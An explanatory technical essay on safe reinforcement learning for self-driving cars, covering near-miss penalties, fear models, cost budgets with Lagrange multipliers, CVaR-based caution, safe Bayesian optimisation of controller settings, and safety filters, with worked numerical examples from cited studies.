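Extrapolation assumes that a crash is a near-miss that went a little further. Safety managers have argued about a similar assumption since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio for industrial accidents of 1 major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety programmes adopted the stronger idea that all three levels have the same causes, so that preventing the small accidents at the bottom also prevents the large ones.

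Driving accidents also form a triangle. Kalra and Paddock's rates amount to one death for about 71 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes, or about 94 injuries and 350 crashes when estimates of unreported events are included. But almost any hazard produces a triangle, because mild events are usually more common than severe ones. The ratios would look the same even if minor crashes and deaths had different causes, such as careless parking and drunk driving at night.

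The best evidence that near-misses and crashes share causes comes from rear-end crashes. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) used data from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. The vehicle in front can slow down in much the same way before a near-crash as before a crash. The outcome then depends on whether the driver behind brakes soon enough and hard enough. A learner can therefore use such near-misses to learn about rear-end crashes.

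The same paper also shows why a fleet can't treat its near-misses as crashes. The recorded near-crashes were a biased sample, so the researchers added only those that resembled a known crash, then adjusted the weights so that the additions would not distort the pattern of real crashes. They had to know what crashes looked like before they could choose which near-misses to use.

US traffic deaths early in the pandemic are evidence against a fixed triangle, in which deaths are a constant share of near-misses. NHTSA's figures imply that traffic from April to June 2020 was about a quarter lower than a year earlier, but deaths barely changed, at 9,164 compared with 9,193. Near-misses probably became less common, since most need a second vehicle nearby, so under a fixed triangle deaths should have fallen too. The comparison is indirect, because NHTSA does not count near-misses, but it suggests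 that some deaths have causes, such as speeding on an open road, that ordinary near-misses do not reflect.

The mix of causes behind crashes also differs between self-driving cars and human drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, and software can't be impaired by alcohol. But software can fail to detect an object at all. The car then computes no gap or closing speed, so it logs no near-miss when luck prevents a collision. Zoox had a detection failure of this kind with heavy smoke at emergency scenes, and counting close encounters from the car's own sensors may not reveal such a fault. An outside record, such as a roadside camera or a second detection system that reviews the recordings later, is more likely to reveal it.

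How much near-misses can teach about serious crashes depends on the type of crash. They are informative if the same chain of events leads to both and only the last step differs, such as how quickly the car brakes. They are of little use for understanding crashes that begin with something the car never noticed.

### What a minor collision adds

Contact is harder to dispute than a near-miss, where people can argue about whether a margin of 1.5 seconds was dangerous. If a car touches a bollard while its software calculates a gap of 20 centimetres, its estimate of its own position, its outline or the bollard is wrong by at least 20 centimetres. The same error may exist at 50 km/h, where even a true gap of 20 centimetres beside a cyclist is frightening. A scrape at 5 km/h reveals the fault with a hundredth of the impact energy it would have at 50 km/h, since energy grows with the square of speed.

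A low-speed scrape reveals less about faults that appear only at high speed, such as late detection of a distant stationary vehicle. Counts of minor collisions are also hard to compare between fleets. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles of autonomous driving from 2009 to 2015, or about 850 per 100 million miles. That is more than twice the highest estimate for human drivers, 382. But seven of the 11 crashes were too mild to require an official report, and people rarely report such bumps. A comparison that Kalra and Paddock describe suggested that Google's cars might have fewer property-damage crashes than human drivers, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

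### Turning near-misses into training

The simplest method is to penalize close approaches as well as contact, with a small penalty that grows as the gap shrinks. A constrained learner can then count these penalties toward a fixed limit. The learner gets feedback earlier this way, because it can learn that a gap was too small without a crash.

The penalty for contact has to be far larger than the total penalty for any plausible period of closeness. Suppose the penalty per decision is 0 at a time to collision of two seconds and rises steadily to 1 at contact. A car that stays 1.8 seconds from collision for ten seconds, as it might in dense traffic, makes 100 decisions with a penalty of 0.1 each, for a total of 10. A collision that ends the episode after one step adds a penalty of only 1, so a learner that minimises the total penalty would prefer the collision. The designer therefore has to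 check the penalties for long encounters as well as short ones.

#### A learned danger signal

A designer has to define danger when using a formula such as time to collision. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had the program learn to recognise danger instead, to keep it from repeating forgotten mistakes. As a policy improves, it stops having disasters, and examples of them disappear from its training data. The network then stops giving dangerous actions low scores, so the policy drifts back towards them and fails again. They compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to hit them.

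Their method trains a second network, the *fear model*, alongside the policy. After each disaster, the program stores the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of each, so the danger examples never fade, and it outputs F(s), the estimated probability that state s will lead to disaster within k steps. The score of each action then moves towards

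r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

which is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted score of the best next action, minus a penalty for entering a state that looks dangerous. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a toy game, a player earned more reward by standing higher on a hill but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary learner quickly found a good policy but kept falling off as training continued. With the fear model, every learner eventually stopped falling. On three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a disaster, the fear model raised every score, but its effect on lives lost varied. In Asteroids the learner lost fewer lives, while in Seaquest it lost them about as often as before.

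The researchers also tried replaying disasters more often without a fear model, but it did not help. In PVP, the takeover method, drawing half of every batch from human-controlled steps did make a large difference. One likely reason is that a takeover record includes the human's better action, while a disaster record contains only the bad one.

The length of the warning, k, decided whether the method worked. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, some runs kept failing with k set to 5 because the fear model raised the alarm only in the last five steps, when the pole was already certain to fall. With k set to 20, the warnings started early enough to act on. A car that needs 39 metres to stop from 25 metres a second would, without braking, reach a stationary truck at that distance in 1.6 seconds. At ten decisions a second, a danger label that covers only the last 16 steps marks states in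 which the crash is already unavoidable, so a useful label has to reach back further. *DRARL* (2025), which retrains driving policies on takeovers, found the same problem. Training that started from the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had usually happened earlier.

#### Staged encounters

Waiting for near-misses is slow, so some researchers create them in simulation. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the surrounding cars to threaten the car being trained without hitting it hard. Earlier work had usually rewarded the surrounding cars for causing collisions. Yang and colleagues argue that this teaches nothing useful, because a car can't escape when four others converge on it from different directions.

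The training method rewarded the other cars for getting close to the learner and staying in its way, and penalised them for the force of any impact. A hard crash therefore scored worse than a gentle bump, so the other cars scored better by easing off even after contact had become likely. The surrounding cars trained while the learner's driving policy was held fixed, then the learner trained while theirs was held fixed, so the difficulty rose with the learner's ability. The idea of matching difficulty to ability comes from educational psychology, where Lev Vygotsky argued that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone.

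In the CARLA simulator, with three surrounding cars on a straight road, impacts stayed mild throughout this training. They were consistently harder when both sides were ordinary reinforcement learners. CARLA's standard traffic produced the mildest impacts, but it avoids collisions and so seldom tests the learner. These results show more about the encounters during training than about how well the resulting driver performs, and they cover only a small part of driving.

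Practice in tight traffic can also teach boldness. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained one starting policy on different mixes of simulated traffic and tested the resulting policies on the same scene. The policy trained on the mix with the smallest safety margins accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. A policy trained on the mix with the fewest vehicles avoided the conflict but swerved off the road. A third slowed down earlier and finished the drive. The paper does not attribute these outcomes to any single feature of the traffic. One plausible reading is that a car that practises only in tight gaps comes to treat them as normal.

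### When the car already did the right thing

Some near-misses involve no error by the car. Suppose a cyclist swerves out from behind a van, and the car brakes at once and stops with half a metre to spare. The time to collision was very short, but the car had no better action available.

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that separates collisions the driving software could have avoided from those it could not. After a simulated collision, the program rewinds the scene by roughly one reaction time and reruns it with changes to the car's driving software. It either searches for different settings of the same software or hands control to a separate policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated chance of failure. Always braking as hard as possible would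 be unsuitable as the separate policy because it can cause a rear-end crash. If no change prevents the collision, Nishiyama and colleagues conclude that it reveals nothing to improve in the software.

The test was applied to collisions, but its logic extends to near-misses. Many reinforcement learning methods change a policy in proportion to an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average choice in that state. If the car already chooses the best action almost every time, the advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes. The near-miss still helps engineers estimate how often cyclists swerve, and they can keep it as a test case for future releases.

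The lesson depends on how far back the program rewinds the event. One second before the cyclist appeared, the car may have had no better option than to carry on and brake when necessary. Five seconds before, it could have slowed down because a parked van was hiding the kerb. With a short rewind, the program would classify the event as unavoidable and miss this lesson. Nishiyama and colleagues avoid long rewinds because they change the whole scene.

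A graded cost penalizes the car for closeness no matter who caused it, so the learner can reduce that cost only by avoiding places where other people make mistakes.

### Does a penalty for closeness make cars hesitant?

Penalizing near-misses can teach a self-driving car to avoid safe merges. Suppose a merge earns 10 points, and the designer subtracts 40 whenever the time to collision drops below two seconds. If 30% of merges into three-second gaps trigger the penalty, even though the following driver slows down comfortably, the average penalty is 12 points, so the learner does best by waiting on the ramp. The figures are invented, but any penalty triggered by harmless encounters has this effect if it is large enough.

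Lipton and colleagues proved that the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the largest share of its time that the best possible policy spends in danger states. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the fear model is accurate. With their Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and a driver who is in danger 1% of the time, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In heavy traffic, where even an excellent driver may be close to others 20% of the time, the limit rises to 0.1. With λ = 40, which they used for the hill game, it rises to 8, and because the reward never exceeds 1, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The definition of danger therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. The penalty does little harm if only states that good drivers avoid are labeled dangerous, but it can make the car useless if the label also covers normal city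 driving.

A uniform penalty also works poorly because the right amount of caution changes abruptly. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) describes a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The turn is safe if the oncoming car slows slightly, but the turning car must stop if the oncoming car speeds up slightly. Neural networks tend to produce similar outputs in similar states, so a single policy may produce something in between, such as creeping halfway into the junction.

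Cao and colleagues trained two driving styles by imitation, one timid and one aggressive, and used reinforcement learning only to decide when to switch between them. The reward included a small penalty for every moment of delay and a very large one for a collision. In two simulators, the combination was safer and more efficient than either style alone, and people who compared recordings of the drives preferred it. The delay penalty gives the learner a reason to start moving again once the danger has passed, which a penalty for closeness would not do on its own.

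Hesitation is also a hazard when the driver behind expects the car to go. A team that penalises closeness therefore needs to measure waiting times and rear-end near-misses as well as the encounters it is trying to prevent.

Training on near-misses also makes them less useful as evidence of risk. Extreme value forecasts assume that all events come from one unchanging distribution. Once a car has learned to keep its time to collision above two seconds, mild near-misses largely disappear, but those that begin with an undetected object remain as frequent. The number of near-misses therefore falls faster than the risk, and a tail fitted to events from the old policy no longer describes the new one. A team can limit this problem by training on one measure, such as time to collision, and evaluating the result with another that is not used in training, such as post-encroachment time computed from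 roadside cameras.

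## How can a learner find its limits in small steps?

A car that incurs a cost for every near-miss still needs a rule for how much cost is acceptable. If the designer forbids all cost, the car may never leave the ramp, but without a limit it will accept near-misses whenever they save enough time. Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning write the rule as a *constrained Markov decision process*. This adds a limit on cost to a Markov decision process, which is the arrangement of states, actions and rewards described earlier, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

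### A budget for violations

The learner has to find the policy that does the following:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, and d is the cost budget, the expected safety violation the designer allows. E is the average over all drives the policy could produce.

The most common way to solve this problem is to put a price on cost. The learner maximises

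expected return − λ × (expected cost − d),

where λ is the price, known as the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of driving, the program raises λ if the car went over budget and lowers it if the car stayed under, but never below zero. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable rate of violations, and the program searches for the penalty that produces it.

Suppose the limit is five near-misses per 100 merges. Merging into a three-second gap earns 10 points and causes a near-miss 20% of the time. Merging into a four-second gap earns 7 points, because the car waits longer, and causes a near-miss 2% of the time. The program subtracts a penalty of λ points for each near-miss, so the shorter gap scores 10 − 0.2λ on average and the longer one 7 − 0.02λ. The longer gap scores higher once λ is above 16.7. The penalty starts at zero, and after every 100 merges the program adds 20 × (near-miss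 rate in those merges − 0.05) to it.

For the first six rounds the car takes three-second gaps, and each round adds 3 to the penalty λ. In those rounds it has 120 near-misses, though the budget allows 30. When λ reaches 18, the car switches to four-second gaps. These cause fewer near-misses than the budget allows, so the penalty drops by 0.6 a round, and after three rounds the car goes back to the shorter gaps. From then on, it repeats a cycle of one round with short gaps and five with long ones, which produces 30 near-misses in 600 merges, exactly what the budget allows.

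The car stays within its limit on near-misses on average, but in one round out of six it has four times as many as the limit allows. It also exceeds the limit throughout the early rounds, before the penalty for near-misses has settled. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a limit on the average still permits unsafe states, and that it protects the car only after training has converged, which is too late if the car is training on a road.

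Real learners change their policies more gradually than this invented car, but they also oscillate. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared constrained algorithms on simulated robots and found that most struggled to settle on a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the cost limit. A very small budget is also hard to meet. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations because the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. Takeovers also provide a sparser training signal as they become rarer.

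The two driving papers propose different repairs. The 2024 method adds a network that checks whether the next few states stay clear of danger, and gives this short-term constraint a price of its own. A price can discourage a dangerous manoeuvre but can't block it, so some violations remain possible while the price is still rising. The 2025 method limits a predicted risk instead of a count of violations:

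risk = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty,

with β between 0 and 1. This number stays informative even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Both teams tested their methods in simulation.

Whether a budget is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft limits suitable in simulation, or where the system can recover from a small violation such as slightly exceeding a target speed. It recommends hard limits for collisions and, in practice, combining soft costs during training with a hard check on each action. *Beyond Safe Execution* used such a check while a real ground vehicle updated one policy across two obstacle courses.

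### Warning the learner before a violation

A constrained learner receives a penalty after the car has already hit something or left the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used a method called SRPL (Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning) to test whether these learners do better when given a forecast of the next violation.

After each simulated drive, the program works backwards through the recording and labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation, capped at 60. If the car leaves the road at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10, and every state before step 40 gets the label 60. A second network learns to predict these labels from the state alone. It outputs a probability for each of 30 intervals, most two steps long, and the policy receives these probabilities as inputs along with its distance readings and speed.

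Lipton and colleagues' fear model made a similar forecast but subtracted it from the score of each action. SRPL leaves the reward and the cost unchanged, so the policy has to learn how to respond to a warning. In a tight merge, it might learn that a brief warning is normal but that it should brake if the warning rises.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added SRPL to five constrained algorithms and trained them on scenes from two datasets of recorded driving, Waymo's and nuPlan. They then tested each policy on 1,000 new scenes from the same dataset. In the table, each arrow points from the result without SRPL to the result with it. As before, each collision or departure from the road adds 2 to the cost.

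| Algorithm | Waymo: cost per scene | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost per scene | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

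Cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons and success rose in six, but only P3O improved on both measures with both sets of scenes. For two algorithms, cost on nuPlan was more than twice as high with the forecast as without it. A team would need to test SRPL on its own learner before assuming that it helps. Even the best of these policies had several times the cost of the recorded human drives, which averaged 0.07 on nuPlan.

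CPO became more cautious with the forecast. Its costs, reward and success rate all fell on both sets of scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute some of the caution of constrained learners generally to *primacy bias*, in which violations early in training lastingly reduce exploration. If so, many early accidents may leave a learner worse at driving, in addition to the harm they cause.

SRPL helped most clearly when the team added random errors to the distance readings. Fairly small errors raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, but CPO with SRPL stayed below 3. These errors were independent random noise, whereas rain or glare distorts a sensor more systematically. Training on varied scenes also helped in some cases. CPO with SRPL had a cost of 0.86 on nuPlan after training on the Waymo scenes, which had more vehicles and intersections, compared with 1.33 after training on nuPlan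 itself.

All of this took place in a simulator that replayed recorded scenes and let other vehicles react. Each forecast took 52 milliseconds, about half the time a real car would have between decisions if it made ten a second.

### Judging an option by its worst outcomes

A learner may forecast danger and still choose the dangerous action if its objective is based on averages. Suppose taking a tight gap is worth 100 with probability 0.98 and −200 with probability 0.02, while waiting is worth a certain 90. Taking the gap has an expected value of 94, so a learner that maximises the average takes it.

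*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average result over a stated worst share of cases. For the tight gap, the worst tenth of cases contains all the bad outcomes, which make up 2% of the total, and another 8% that turned out well:

(0.02 × −200 + 0.08 × 100) / 0.10 = 40.

Waiting has no bad cases, so its worst tenth also averages 90, and a learner that maximises CVaR over the worst tenth therefore waits. The learner is more cautious when it averages over a smaller share of the worst cases. Over the worst half, taking the gap averages 88, so the learner still waits, but with any share above 60% it takes the gap. Over the worst fiftieth, taking the gap averages −200.

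In this example, a designer could get the same caution from a larger penalty. If the bad outcome counted as −410 instead of −200, the gap's expected value would drop to 89.8. But a penalty works only if the learner's estimate of the 2% probability is about right. A car that has never rolled over may estimate the probability of a rollover as zero, and then no penalty, however large, will affect its choice. CVaR becomes more useful when the learner also measures how uncertain its estimates are.

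### Speed limits that widen with experience

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combined CVaR with such a measure to teach a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast over rough ground. It separately trains several *critics*, which are networks that estimate the return of an action. Each critic outputs a probability for every range of possible returns instead of a single average. The critics' estimates converge for actions that the car has tried many times, but tend to differ for unfamiliar actions because no data has pulled them together.

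The program then pools the critics' predictions and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of the pool. Suppose ten critics evaluate a faster turn. Nine predict a certain return of 100, and the last predicts a 20% chance of −200 and an 80% chance of 100. The pool then has a 2% chance of −200, so the expected value is again 94 and the worst tenth again averages 40. If each critic's worst tenth were calculated separately, the ten results would average (9 × 100 − 200)/10 = 70. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled figure is never higher than this average. The difference, 30 here, is an extra penalty for disagreement among the critics.

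That penalty shrinks as the critics train on more data. If further driving shows that the turn is harmless, the tenth critic's prediction comes to match the others and the CVaR rises to 100. If the turn does go wrong 2% of the time, all ten critics learn to predict this and the CVaR stays at 40. The car therefore avoids an unfamiliar action until it has better evidence, and keeps avoiding one that experience has shown to be risky.

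The car also needs a safe way to gather that evidence, so RACER starts with a low limit on the speed that the policy can command. It then adjusts this limit in whichever direction improves the pooled CVaR. While the critics' estimates differ for speeds near the limit, raising it would worsen the pooled CVaR, so the limit stays where it is. Once the car has driven near the limit often enough for the estimates to consistently indicate that this is safe, the limit rises a little, and the car begins to collect data at the new speed. A smooth cap on the policy's output leaves commands well inside the limit almost unchanged, so the car keeps what it learned at lower speeds.

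#### What happened on the small car and in simulation

The real car drove a figure of eight outdoors, guided by GPS checkpoints, and was rewarded for its speed towards the next one. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with the standard algorithm SAC.

| Measure | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final average speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

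With RACER, the car learned to drive 14% faster than with the other method and had half as many failures, two instead of four. But if the two methods were equally likely to fail, six failures would still split at least this well in RACER's favour about a third of the time.

The simulated results are much stronger. Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 250,000 steps, and a failure means a rollover.

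| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER with no measure of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER with no speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

The Lagrange multiplier prevented only 5% of the rollovers on flat ground and 13% on bumpy ground, as one would expect from a penalty that starts low and rises only after violations. RACER prevented 76% on flat ground and 72% on bumpy ground. Removing either the measure of ignorance or the speed limits raised the number of rollovers by more than half, so both help prevent rollovers. Without the speed limits, the extra failures came mainly at the start of training, and the final speed was about the same.

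The more cautious learner ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest this is because rare disasters distort an ordinary critic's estimates, so a learner that has fewer disasters gets better estimates sooner. Their recordings also show why several critics help. In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the group detected the danger, so the expected return stayed high but the CVaR dropped at once. In another case, the policy saved the car by steering in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do.

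Caution helped only up to a point. A policy trained on roughly the worst tenth of outcomes was faster and rolled over far less than one trained on the average. Performance dropped sharply when training used only the worst twentieth or less.

Even RACER's 69 rollovers would end any programme with a full-size car. Stachowicz and Levine say they did not aim for a true safety constraint of the kind full-scale autonomous driving would need, and they claim no guarantee. Their method also assumes that some region of actions is safe from the start. Driving slowly meets that condition for a small car alone on a field, but a car that joins a motorway at 40 km/h endangers everyone behind it. For merging, the designer would need another cautious starting point, such as accepting only very long gaps in traffic.

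Some earlier work used larger vehicles. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Ahn (2019) trained controllers to keep violations of chosen safety limits low, and showed them working on a tenth-scale car and a full-size off-road vehicle, the MRZR.

### Raising a cornering speed without crossing the limit

RACER reduces the number of failures, but some other methods are designed to prevent all of them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests a new setting only if earlier trials show that it must be safe. The original experiments were on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, but the method suits any machine with a few adjustable settings.

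SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting. The range is narrow near settings that the machine has tried and wide elsewhere. The designer supplies three more things, namely a starting setting known to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a number L that limits how fast safety can change from one setting to the next. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already known to be safe,

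(lowest plausible safety at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

A car learning how fast it can take a bend might measure safety as the smallest distance between its wheels and the edge of the lane, with a minimum of 0.3 metres. The designer assumes that each extra km/h reduces that distance by at most 0.1 metres. At 40 km/h the car measures 1.0 metres, give or take 0.1, so the lowest plausible value is 0.9. That leaves 0.6 metres above the minimum, so the car can add 0.6/0.1 = 6 km/h and try speeds up to 46 km/h.

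| Speed tried | Measured distance | Lowest plausible distance | Next speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1.00 m | 0.90 m | 46 km/h |
| 46 km/h | 0.70 m | 0.60 m | 49 km/h |
| 49 km/h | 0.55 m | 0.45 m | 50.5 km/h |

Each step is half as long as the one before. If the distance keeps shrinking by 5 centimetres per km/h, the car approaches 52 km/h but never exceeds it. The true limit is 54 km/h, and the car stops 2 km/h short because of the 10-centimetre uncertainty in the measurement. Repeated laps at the same speed would reduce that uncertainty and recover some of the difference. SafeOpt automatically picks the next setting to test, choosing the most uncertain one among those that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set.

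Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, every trial stays above the threshold and the algorithm finds nearly the best setting reachable through safe steps. The proof depends on the designer's assumptions about the bend. If the road is wet and the car actually loses 0.25 metres per km/h, the first step from 40 to 46 km/h uses 1.5 metres when only 1.0 is available. The car then leaves its lane on the second trial despite following the rule exactly.

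#### A test on a family car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* that SafeOpt's guarantee rarely holds in practice. The guarantee requires a bound on the mathematical complexity of the unknown safety function, which engineers have no good way to judge. As far as Menn and colleagues know, every practical application has used a rule of thumb instead, which invalidates the proof. They also note that an earlier race-car experiment with this family of methods reported some safety violations, although it tuned only one setting.

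Their own version drops the complexity bound and needs only the steepness limit L and a worst-case measurement error, both of which an engineer can estimate from simulation and experience. If both estimates are right, every trial is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. This version still uses the Gaussian process to help choose which safe setting to try next, but not to determine which settings are safe.

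The team used this method to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. Each lap tested one combination of settings, and the car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On the longest straight, the program imitated a gust of wind by giving the controller a false reading that the car was 1 metre off course. The car's rate of turn then had to stay below 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) a second. This second limit was needed because some settings that followed the bends closely made the car sway on the straight.

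With one adjustable setting, 15 trials improved the controller's score by 70%. With three settings, 13 more trials improved it by 28% from a new starting point. The car stayed within both limits in all 28 trials. In the first experiment, the best setting was close to the edge of the safe set.

A communication fault gave the optimiser some wrong measurements during the tests. Such errors can exceed the assumed worst case, so the tests may have stayed within the limits partly because of luck or cautious values of L, rather than the proof alone. In simulation, neither the new method nor SafeOpt broke a limit in 100 runs of each experiment, so those runs don't show that the new method is safer. Both methods also tune only a few parameters in an existing controller. A neural driving policy can have millions, and no team could drive enough laps to explore them all in small, safe steps.

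### Finding the limit by slipping a little

SafeOpt stops short of the limit, so it never measures the limit directly. Racing teams often accept a small slip, because a tyre that has just begun to slide shows where the grip ends.

*Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a full-size electric car built for Formula Student, a competition for university teams. The software scales signs of instability, such as wheel slip and distance from the planned path, so that 1 means the handling limit, and it can combine several of them. It also stores a grip factor for each point on the track. After each lap, it lowers the factor wherever the highest of these values was above 1 and raises it wherever that value was below 1, so the car drives faster there on the next lap.

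The fastest speed through a bend is √(a/κ), where a is the sideways acceleration the car can sustain and κ is the curvature (1 divided by the radius). Suppose the grip factor in a bend of 20 metres' radius is 0.80, which allows 12.5 metres a second, and the car slips slightly, with a stability value of 1.1. If the software corrects by half of the excess over 1, the grip factor drops to 0.75 and the speed on the next lap drops to 12.1 metres a second, a reduction of 3% in that bend alone.

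Over ten laps, the average lap time was 26.90 seconds, 8% less than the 29.30 seconds for a version with a fixed, cautious grip factor. Bergerhoff and colleagues also report a 35% improvement, but this compares the last lap with the first, which began from a standstill.

Storing a factor for every point matters for safety as well as speed. In a simulated comparison, cars using a single factor for the whole lap or for each section had to slow down throughout the lap or section after slipping in one place. A sudden change in the factor between laps or sections could also make the car slide. In competition, the team capped the car's speed at 14 metres a second, but its wheels still locked on the last lap as it braked on a stretch with two types of asphalt.

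A human driver who was new to the car and the track skidded on the first lap, reached his best time by about the third, and was still around three seconds faster than the software on the tenth. Bergerhoff and colleagues point out that he could recover from overestimating the grip more easily than the software could, so he could take larger risks. The size of a safe step depends on how well the learner can correct a mistake, as well as on how much it has learned.

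A slight slide that loses a car some time on an empty race track may put it into the oncoming lane on a public road, and grip in the same bend can change by the next morning. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that first explores its physical limits to map how hard it can brake, accelerate and corner in combination. To deal with changing grip, the software then shrinks the permitted range when temperatures change or when the car's motion departs from its predictions. It can therefore slow the car as the prediction error grows, before the car loses control, but comparing predicted and actual motion reveals little about grip unless the car is already driving near the limit.

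A learner can also find out where the limit lies without crossing it. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) used a result from control theory to characterise trajectories that only just avoid a violation. They concentrated the training data around these trajectories because states far inside the limit provide little information about where it lies. In simulation and in experiments with a racing car controlled jointly by a human and a computer, the program learned the boundary faster and had fewer failures. The learned boundary served as a safety filter that took about 3 milliseconds to run.

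## How can an unsafe action be stopped before the car carries it out?

A cost budget limits only the average cost, so a policy that stays within it over a thousand merges can still pull out in front of a truck on one of them. A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each action from the policy, predicts where it would lead, and replaces it if the result is unsafe. The policy can then explore inside a protected region, even when its network is untrained and its actions are close to random.

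*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) sorts filters by what they do with an unsafe action. *Action masking* removes unsafe options before the policy chooses, which suits a short list such as "keep lane" and "change left". *Action replacement* substitutes a prepared safe action, such as full braking. *Action projection* changes the policy's chosen action to the closest safe one, so a command to steer 10 degrees left might become 6 degrees. Working out which actions are safe is harder, and engineers have four main ways of doing it.

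### Shields built from traffic rules

A *shield* enforces rules that an engineer has written in a formal language. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, turned highway rules into inequalities. One of them allows a lane change only if the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane are further away than a safe distance:

safe distance = v_rear²/(2a) − v_front²/(2a) + δ × v_rear.

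Here v_rear and v_front are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, a is the hardest braking that both can manage, and δ is the rear driver's reaction time. If the front vehicle brakes fully, this distance is just enough for the rear one to stop behind it.

Suppose a car merges at 25 metres per second in front of a driver doing 30, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 17 metres if the driver reacts instantly, but 47 metres if the driver takes one second to react. Wang set the reaction time to zero for simplicity, so a shield with that setting would permit merges that leave a human driver far too little room.

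Rules have the advantage that a regulator can read them, but other drivers break them. If someone cuts in illegally, the car may be unable to restore the safe distance at once. Wang's program then allows less than the full safe distance to the vehicle behind, as long as the two vehicles do not touch, and allows the car several steps to rebuild the distance ahead.

### Working backwards from the wall

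*Reachability analysis* calculates in advance the states from which a car can still stay safe. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) did this for a racing car one-tenth the size of a real one in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*. They divided a map of the track into squares, 40 to the metre, and defined a state as one square combined with one of 41 directions in which the car could point. The program first counted every state on the track as safe. It then removed each state from which all nine steering options led off the track, then each state from which all nine led to a state already removed, and repeated this last step until there were no more states to remove. Each remaining state had at least one steering option that led to another safe state.

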